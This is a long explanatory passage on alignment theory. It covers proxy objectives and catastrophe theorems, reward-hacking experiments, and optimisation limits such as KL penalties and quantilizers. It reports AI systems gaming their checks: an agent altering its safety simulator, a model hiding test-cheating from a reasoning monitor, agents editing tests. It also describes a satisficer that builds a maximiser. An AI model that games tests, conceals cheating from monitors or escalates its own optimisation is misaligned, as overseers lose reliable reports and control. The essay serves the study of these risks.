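Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one didn't, the agent could reduce it a little further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. Their second theorem gives conditions under which this is not merely wasteful but as bad as one likes, with utility falling below any level that anyone cares to name. There are two conditions:

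- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set, which here means a closed set that doesn't stretch to infinity.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition fails if the family is always willing to swap one unit of variety for one unit of savings and the shop offers the same rate. The assistant can then keep swapping forever without making anyone worse off. The condition typically holds when returns diminish, so that each further euro saved matters less to the family and each further loss of variety matters more. When both conditions hold, it makes no difference which attributes the designers leave out or which algorithm the agent uses.

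The second condition is easy to overlook. A catastrophe requires that the omitted attribute can fall a long way, as the health of everyone on Earth can, and that the agent can push it down. In the platform example, the agent stops reducing well-being at zero, because the constraint uses squares and going below zero would free no resources. The designers end up two points worse off than when they started.

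The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who can revise it can keep making gains. These people choose the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources used, let the agent improve those briefly, and then choose again. This works as long as the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in, and doesn't obstruct them. If the agent may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect attributes they haven't thought to list.

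*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Neth (2026) found the model insightful but objected that it covers too few kinds of proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attribute completely. A proxy could respond to everything people care about but combine those things more simply than people do. For example, a family might value variety a great deal on Sundays and hardly at all on Mondays, while the assistant gives it the same moderate weight every day. That assistant won't buy only lentils unless the savings are enormous.

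### A rare error in the worst place

Cross and colleagues ask how closely an agent's values must match people's for the agent to be safe to deploy. They imagine researchers who can't make the two sets of values identical but can guarantee that they are similar in some specified way. People give each state of the world *x* the value f(x), and the agent gives it g(x). The agent then optimises the world with power *k*, starting from a probability distribution *p* that gives every state a nonzero probability.

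An optimiser, in their definition, is any rule that turns *k*, *g* and *p* into a new distribution over states and meets these conditions:

- With zero power, the distribution stays as it was.
- More power never lowers the expected value of *g*.
- As power grows without limit, the probability of ending in a state whose *g* falls short of the maximum by any fixed amount goes to zero.
- As power grows without limit, the expected value of *g* approaches its maximum.

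The last two conditions are equivalent when values have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all the paper's theorems. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, meets the definition. It makes the probability of each state proportional to p(x)·e^(k·g(x)), which gradually shifts probability towards the states that the agent values most.

Cross and colleagues call the agent's values η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected value to people ends up at or below η as power grows without limit. Values are catastrophic outright if people end up with the worst state there is. The definition is demanding because it excludes values that lead to disaster under only some optimisers. It is also loose, since the worst available state might not be very bad.

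In their simplest model the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The researchers guarantee that *f* and *g* differ in at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, then a catastrophic proxy passes this test exactly when

β ≥ 1/|X|.

Allowing the agent to be wrong about a single state is enough to make every optimiser head for the worst state. In the proof, the agent's values match people's everywhere except in that state, which the agent gives a value of 1. If β is any smaller, the agent's values can't differ from people's at all.

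Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each switch sends one train straight or into a turn. Turning delays a train, and the trains collide if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
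| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings. If all four start equally likely, the Boltzmann rule gives the crash a probability of 25% at *k* = 0, 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99% at *k* = 50. A junction with twenty switches has about a million settings, so the researchers would need an error rate below one in a million to rule out every catastrophic proxy.

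There is more room for error if people regard some states as perfect. An agent that gave 1 to a perfect state as well as to the crash might end up in either, so a proxy that guarantees disaster has to mark down every perfect state too. For people who distinguish at least three levels of value, the threshold rises to

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / |X|.

If people rated "both go straight" at 1.0, a proxy would have to be wrong about half of the settings at the junction, instead of a quarter, to be catastrophic. This protection depends on both scales stopping at 1. If the agent could value the crash at 2, one error would again be enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

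The error rate is a crude test, though, because it treats a misjudged delay and a misjudged crash alike. A railway engineer would check the crash first, and that check would rule out the proxy in the table. Such a check works only for dangers people can name in advance, as does Nayebi's advice on oversight.

The second model replaces the list of states with a continuous world, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Values now vary smoothly, and the researchers use sampling to guarantee that the agent's values differ from people's by more than α in less than a fraction β of cases. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee. To build one, Cross and colleagues start with people's values and add a narrow spike at the worst state, high enough to make that state the agent's favourite. They can always make the spike thin enough to pass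 the test.

The harm comes entirely from the exceptions that β allows. If the two sets of values never differed by more than α, the agent's favourite state would be within 2α of the best. A very thin spike is as hard to find by sampling as the rare states in Nayebi's construction, both for the agent and for a tester. The proxy becomes dangerous when the agent searches much more widely, or much more cleverly, than the testers did. The definition of an optimiser leaves out this difficulty, because an agent with unlimited power finds every spike.

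In the third model, which follows Neth's suggestion, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about and always wants more of each, but may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues consider a restaurant agent that wants to serve many meals and satisfy its customers. They prove that if the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some efficient combination is worth η or less to people. A combination is efficient if no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Serving as many meals as possible while satisfying nobody could be efficient for the restaurant, so some proxy would lead the agent to do that.

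How wrong the weights must be depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent maximises *a* + 2*b*. If *a*² + *b*² can be at most 100, the agent's choice is worth 17.9 to people, 20% less than the best available value of 22.4. If the limit is instead that *a* + *b* can be at most 10, the agent drops *a* entirely and people lose half the value. Under the curved limit, an agent that maximises a weighted sum gives up *a* completely only if its weight on *a* is zero, which is the same as leaving *a* out. Neth's point therefore matters in practice, because a proxy with moderately wrong weights can satisfy this model's test and lose only part of the value. The worst state of all can also be efficient, but only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge.

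### How much a designer would have to specify

These three models show that some of the proxies a test would accept are bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will do catastrophically badly on average unless the designer has put an enormous amount of information into that objective.

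In the paper's setting, a true reward function r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down, so the agent receives a fixed proxy reward function r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, so the paper calls them consequentialist.

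Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy uses no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that any such policy achieves. Giving a capable agent an uninformed objective is much worse. If a superintelligent robot maximised some random function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. V̄ is the highest expected true reward from maximising an uninformed objective.

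Marklund and colleagues have in mind situations where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They set a safety threshold, V†, between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies under the best uninformed objective, and they count performance below V† as catastrophic. Catastrophe is therefore defined relative to what happens if the agent does nothing useful, and its severity depends on how much there is to lose.

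Their Theorem 1 gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy must be at least that many bits long. The message might consist of code, written principles or thousands of human judgements.

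KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities, it is the sum of P(x)·log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). The theorem applies it to two biased coins, the first landing heads with probability V† and the second with probability *q* = V̄ + σ̄/2:

KL(V† ‖ q) = V†·log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†)·log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q)).

With V† at 0.5, this is about 4 bits when *q* is 0.001 and about 9 bits when *q* is one in a million. So the factor grows slowly as good outcomes become rarer, and in simple cases it is roughly V† times the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome.

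The other factor, 1/p_att, reflects the designer's ignorance of what will be possible. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p_att is the highest attainability of any outcome. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, the designer has to provide for about a thousand contingencies.

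A toy case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. A family must leave the assistant a ranked list of dinners before anyone knows what the shop will have. Each dinner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe and is randomly assigned to one of a thousand groups. The shop will stock the ingredients for exactly one group, and the assistant will make the highest-ranked dinner in that group, so the family needs a safe dinner at the top of every group. Identifying a safe dinner among a thousand candidates takes about 10 bits, so doing this for every group takes about 10,000 bits. If the family accepts an even chance of an unsafe dinner, 4 bits per group, or 4,000 in total, may be enough.

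Marklund and colleagues give the realistic example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The designer can forbid this once someone notices it, but they argue that there are too many other ways to fail for anyone to list in advance.

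They estimate that it might take terabytes to specify one complete outcome for such an agent, including every future prompt and log, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to find any safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe a particular one. Most lines in a log could contain anything without making a blackout more likely. A billion contingencies would take only half a gigabyte at 4 bits each, though the requirement would be hopeless to meet at a terabyte each. Nobody has measured either factor for a real system, so the theorem doesn't establish that the requirement is out of reach.

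### The assumptions behind the large numbers

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that one fire is bad would learn nothing about the next fire. Human preferences about different outcomes are related. A short instruction such as "don't let anyone get hurt" rules out a vast number of outcomes, although an agent may misunderstand it.

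Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem, and in Theorem 2 they allow the agent to generalise within groups of similar outcomes. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p_att is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

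The result depends heavily on that argument. Suppose a group contains a thousand outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a thousand. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the designer still faces a thousand contingencies. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. For example, a family that would be happy with any vegetable soup does not need a separate plan for each missing vegetable. Independence between groups is also doubtful, since a rule against hurting people applies to kitchens, roads and power stations.

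Both theorems also assume that what is possible is unrelated to what is desirable. In a world that people have built, the two are often related. Shops stock food because people want to eat it, so a random purchase from a grocer is much more likely to be edible than a random arrangement of molecules. An agent powerful enough to remake its surroundings would depend less on this advantage.

Marklund and colleagues also assume a fixed objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did. They expect an agent to do better if it keeps learning what people want while it works, since the designer then doesn't have to foresee everything. They also prove that an agent with a poorly informed proxy can beat V₀ if its optimisation is limited by the right amount. They say their results apply to any objective that current methods of AI development produce, but note that developers often stop training early and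 then freeze the system, so it may not be maximising the objective at all.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one. With a strict test, they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned, and they describe the spike in their continuous model as not particularly natural. Training tends to favour simple functions, which might make such spikes rare. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency doesn't give a probability without further assumptions about the training process.

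### Whether learned values would err so badly

Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, made the related objection that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a very specific kind of small error, in which someone writes out human values and forgets a whole component. She thinks that what an AI learns from examples would probably be much closer to human values. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a system that has learned from photographs will usually produce something that looks like a face. It will still have flaws, but not ones that remove something essential. She also doubts that an AI with slightly wrong values would destroy everything worthwhile, especially if people can keep correcting it.

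This is a good reason to expect typical errors to be small, but a weaker reason to expect a small error in the option that scores highest. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that neural networks would classify with great confidence, and found some that looked to people like static or abstract patterns. The networks were accurate on ordinary photographs, but they made mistakes on images that nobody would normally take, and the search found those images. Grace's comparison works better for a system that produces typical faces than for one that looks for the most face-like image possible.

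Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people, since human values also differ and nothing in the argument limits it to machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with perfect experiences that correspond to nothing real, and Yudkowsky treats both as futures without value. A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and one who wants only to prevent suffering may agree about almost every practical question, but the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with great power, or even trust themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their mind.

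Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people, if they gained that much power, would produce a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, a difference in values isn't necessarily fatal. Defenders of fragility could reply that people, unlike an AI, would converge on similar values after enough reflection. Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Some values may also saturate, so that a modest share of the universe satisfies them almost completely. Carlsmith asks why, if this protects people from one another's extremes, developers couldn't build AI systems whose values also saturate.

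Carlsmith also points out that Yudkowsky's standard is demanding, since it requires an AI that can safely reshape every galaxy it reaches without accepting any human correction. Hardly any person would meet that standard, and an assistant with a spending limit and an off switch doesn't need to. In the grocery table, the family did best when the assistant compared somewhere between ten and a few hundred baskets, even though its objective was no more accurate with those numbers of baskets than with ten thousand.

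### Reward hacking in trained systems

Experiments on reward hacking give some evidence of this effect. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In a traffic simulation, for example, the agent was meant to shorten journeys but was rewarded for a high average speed. Some of the more capable agents blocked cars from joining the motorway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast while the other cars waited. In several cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, so the change was hard to predict from weaker agents' results.

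Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in language models as in the grocery table. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of these imitations, its score from the large reward model rose at first and later fell, while its score from the imitation kept rising. The decline was gradual, which resembles Neth's moderately wrong proxy more than a spike at the worst possible state.

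In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model training on coding tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks. When they penalised written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. The penalty also relied on a proxy, because it measured what the model wrote about cheating rather than whether it cheated.

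*ImpossibleBench* (2026), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures this kind of cheating by giving coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. Some agents did so by editing the tests. Marklund and colleagues cite this behaviour as a small-scale version of what their grid agent does to its simulator.

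These experiments support the claim that optimisation exploits gaps in an objective, and Pan's results suggest that greater capability can make the problem worse. They are much weaker evidence that the result is catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues describe most known cases of reward hacking as benign, and say that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The damage was small partly because the agents were in simulations and test suites, where cutting off a motorway or deleting a test affects nobody. An agent controlling a real grid could cause a blackout before anyone discovered that its safety tests had stopped working.

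## How limits on optimisation can keep an imperfect objective safe

The shopping assistant served its family best when it compared a moderate number of baskets, because it then rarely came across one it had badly overrated. Staying close to ordinary behaviour can protect an agent in the same way.

Developers already limit optimisation in two ways, both of which Marklund and colleagues recommend as safeguards. Early stopping lets the agent learn for only a limited time. KL regularisation subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, and the penalty grows as the agent's behaviour departs from that of a base model. For a chatbot, the base model is usually the language model before reinforcement learning.

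### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues prove that the right amount of constraint can make even a very uninformative objective useful, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Their constrained agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · E_P[r̂] − KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here E_P[r̂] is the expected proxy reward when the agent draws its policy from P. The baseline P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows the baseline, and as λ grows it approaches a pure maximiser. The solution gives each policy a probability proportional to P₀(π)·e^(λ·f(π)), where f(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward. This is the Boltzmann rule that Cross and colleagues use as an example of an optimiser.

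Suppose the baseline picks uniformly at random from 1,000 dinner plans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the family values 900 of them at 0.5 and 99 at 0.8. The last plan is spoiled shellfish, which they value at −1. The shopping assistant's proxy matches the family's values for every plan except the shellfish, which it scores at 1.

| λ | Chance of shellfish | Average value to the family |
|---|---|---|
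| 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.62 |
| 15 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 50 | over 99% | −0.99 |

A little pressure helps because it mostly shifts the assistant from decent dinners to good ones. The average peaks at λ = 9, but at that pressure the assistant serves shellfish about 37 times as often as the baseline does. The safest pressure in this example is zero, not the pressure that gives the best average.

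The theorem states that for any positive amount of information *K*, however small, there is some λ above zero and some proxy carrying at most *K* bits about the true reward for which the agent's expected true reward exceeds V₀, the most an uninformed policy can achieve. The main condition is that the baseline's policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise the agent gains nothing by choosing among them.

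To prove this, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. At λ = 0 the agent earns V₀. As λ starts to rise, its true reward increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the baseline's policies. That rate is positive, so some small amount of optimisation pressure must raise the true reward above V₀.

The proof doesn't show how far λ can rise before the agent does worse, or how large the gain is. If η is tiny, the improvement might go unnoticed. The proof also uses a proxy built so that its errors are unrelated to what people want, which might not be true of a designer's actual proxy. For example, if an assistant prefers cheap baskets and the cheap ones are mostly worse, even slight optimisation pressure does harm. The designer would also have to measure true reward to find the best λ, but is using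 a proxy because true reward is hard to specify or measure.

### Where the true score peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted formulas to the rise and fall of scores from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The language models they optimised were from the long-obsolete GPT-3 series, so the shape of the curves matters more than the particular scores.

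One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from the original model is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*, and

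d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy erode them. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. A developer who could check true quality at low optimisation pressure might therefore be able to predict where to stop.

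In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did no better than early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made that score level off sooner. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another. Some changes in behaviour increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can matter a great deal.

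In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. This result is more reassuring than Pan's simulations, in which more capable agents often exploited the reward more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also caution that their formulas may not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

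*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. It measured true quality using GPT-4's verdicts, which are themselves only a proxy for human judgement. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which models can exploit by writing more, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Both sets of experiments measured average answer quality, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

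### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that a KL penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose that, under the base model, the chance that a basket's proxy score exceeds *t* is 1/t², and that the very high scores are all errors. The assistant can copy the base model 99.9% of the time and choose a basket that scores over 100,000 the other 0.1%. This adds about 100 to its average score. The base model would choose such a basket once in ten billion times, so the KL divergence is about

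0.001 × log₂(0.001 / 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.02 bits.

If the assistant does this only once in a million times but chooses baskets that score over 100 million, it gains the same 100 points on average and uses only 0.00003 bits. It can therefore reach any average score with almost no bits, while the family's dinners hardly change. This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of a score above *t* were 2^(−t), a gain of 100 points would require about 100 bits, whatever method the assistant used.

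"Catastrophic" here means that the agent's proxy reward grows without limit while its true utility is no higher than the base model's. Such an agent is useless but not necessarily dangerous. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

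A more direct problem with using a KL penalty as a safeguard is that it averages over everything the agent does, so it can permit a very large increase in the probability of one rare action. Suppose the base model does something disastrous once in a million choices. An agent with a KL divergence of only 1 bit from the base model could do it 7% of the time, and one with a divergence of 6.6 bits could do it 38% of the time.

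### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting each action separately. Her agent, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a trusted distribution γ, such as the actions a careful person might take, each with its probability.
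2. The agent ranks these actions by its own estimate of their expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability.
4. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

When *q* = 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the trusted distribution includes.

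Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action *a* does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

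The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility by the agent's own estimate. A rule that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every action's probability within this limit, and it achieves the highest expected utility by raising the probabilities of the best-ranked actions to the limit first.

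A quantilizer choosing among the 1,000 dinner plans does as follows:

| q | Chance of shellfish | Average value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −1.00 |

At *q* = 0.1, the family eats better than at any value of λ, and the assistant serves shellfish less often than at the best λ. This setting works so well because about a tenth of the plans happen to be good, which the designer would not normally know.

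If the trusted distribution leads to disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes disaster at most once in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is log₂(1/*q*), or 6.6 bits. An agent limited only to that same KL divergence could cause the disaster 38% of the time.

But the risk adds up over repeated choices. After 100 choices the bound on the total risk is 1%, and after 10,000 it is 100%, which makes it useless. A service that handled ten million orders a day would reach that point in about a minute and a half. The true risk may be much lower, because the bound assumes that the disastrous action always ranks in the top 1%. But to guarantee a total risk below 1% over ten million choices, the trusted distribution would have to lead to disaster less than once in 100 billion choices.

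Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. An assistant can buy a basket only if that basket is among the *n* it draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance of getting it in a single draw. So an assistant that picks from 100 baskets drawn from a careful shopper's habits is at most 100 times as likely as the shopper to buy any given basket, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

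### Single steps and whole policies

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Bleach and ammonia cleaner, for example, give off toxic gas when mixed. Suppose a trusted shopper buys bleach on 1% of Mondays and ammonia cleaner on 1% of Tuesdays, independently, so they buy both in an average of one week in 10,000. If an assistant quantilizes each day's choice with *q* = 0.01, and each product ranks first on its day, it will buy both every week. If it instead quantilizes over plans covering both days, with the same *q*, it will buy both in at most 1% of weeks.

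The gap widens with more steps. Quantilizing thirty choices separately with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10³⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, while quantilizing the whole sequence makes it at most ten times as likely. Separate quantilizing is fine if each purchase causes harm independently of the others, because the total expected harm is still at most 1/*q* times the shopper's.

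Quantilizing whole policies is safer than quantilizing each action separately, but much less useful. Suppose an assistant makes 100 independent purchases, each from options a trusted shopper might choose, and the quality of those options is normally distributed. Choosing from the top 1% of options each time improves every purchase by about 2.7 standard deviations on average. Choosing from the top 1% of complete shopping plans improves each purchase by only about 0.27, because few of the shopper's plans are excellent throughout.

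*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes an intermediate approach for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step. It replaces the general unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward function, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy that depends only on the current state. The penalty has to accrue step by step, so the model can represent the danger of the two cleaning products only if the state records what is already in the cupboard.

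### Hidden benefits and tests of the idea

Taylor's bound includes harms but not benefits, which matters if actions from the trusted distribution have benefits that the proxy omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy reward and a part the proxy omits. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least −*k* over the trusted demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus *k*/*q*.

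This guarantee disappears if the missing part can be positive or negative without limit. For example, the trusted shopper's cheap baskets might make the family ill while the expensive ones keep them healthy, so on average the family does fairly well. A quantilizer that selects for low prices would keep the cheap baskets and lose the health benefits of the expensive ones. Carey proves that in this case only pure imitation has a guarantee. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

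Carey also considers the case where the harm that the objective omits can never exceed some amount *c*. A maximiser then loses at most *c*, and either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest where the overlooked harms could be enormous and the overlooked benefits are limited.

Carey tested the method in three simulated games with misleading rewards, using 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts per game. One game rewarded a car for being far to the right, though its task was to reach the finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the goal was for it to travel. In the third, a pinball player could score well by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

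The maximisers exploited the flawed reward in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers each time. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than the imitator at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed the quantilizers' performance. The programs only approximated true quantilizers because they had to learn the top fraction of behaviour from a limited number of examples. The tests support quantilizing over unrestricted maximising, but they give little reason to prefer it to copying people.

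### Whether the trusted baseline is safe

A quantilizer's safety depends on its baseline. In Cross and colleagues' railway junction example, the agent wrongly ranks the setting that causes a crash as the best of four. If its baseline picks all four equally often, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will crash the trains half the time. If its baseline is a human signaller who causes a crash once in a million settings, the same quantilizer will do so at most twice in a million. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers as one design that doesn't rely solely on training before deployment, but the benefit depends on finding a baseline as safe as the signaller.

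It is hard to confirm that a baseline is this safe. Three million trials without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, that the baseline's disaster rate is below one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can multiply that rate by up to 100, so its own rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. In practice the baseline would probably be a model trained to imitate people, and its errors might be most common in unfamiliar situations that the trials did not cover.

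A safe baseline may also rule out the most valuable actions. MIRI gives the example of an AI designed to cure cancer. A maximiser might lower the cancer rate by causing another fatal disease, and a quantilizer is less likely to do this because people would almost never do it. But people would also very rarely find a real cure. If a trusted researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing one, *q* must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to propose it reliably. The bound then allows expected harm of up to a billion times the researcher's.

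Taylor suggests a partial remedy called targeted-impact quantilization, in which the designer specifies a domain where the agent must have little impact and allows it more impact elsewhere. This could preserve more of the benefits of maximising, but the designer has to know which domain needs protection.

### Deliberate handicaps

A simpler approach is to make the system less capable. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting an AI's computing power and memory, and deliberately reducing its performance on some tasks to a human level. A chess program designed to play like a beginner is artificially stupid in their sense. They surveyed the limits of human intelligence to decide which limits to build in.

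Such handicaps can prevent an AI from finding the strange options that its objective overrates. They are also easier to specify than human values. A memory limit, for example, is a number. But they don't keep the AI's behaviour close to a safe baseline. An agent as clever as an ordinary person can still do anything a malicious or careless person can, and thousands of copies of it could do more. An agent whose choices fall only slightly short of the best isn't kept close to a safe baseline either, because its mistakes could lead to any outcome.

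In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments apply this approach by capping the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems. He thinks systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy are the most dangerous, and wants developers to build powerful tools that don't combine all three. A cap would limit capability more reliably than developers' voluntary restraint if governments could enforce it. But computation is a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can achieve more with the same amount.

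### Whether the limits would last

The agent itself might have reason to remove a limit. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers may want to become maximisers. Suppose a family's assistant accepts any plan that gives a 95% chance of dinner for under €10. It could easily meet this standard by building a second AI that minimises the price, and nothing in its goal discourages this, even though the family never asked for a maximiser.

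MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If the trusted person would build one only once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. This works for a baseline of shoppers but less well for a baseline of programmers, who run optimisation software every day. Some of that software might be dangerous when a much more capable agent chooses what it optimises.

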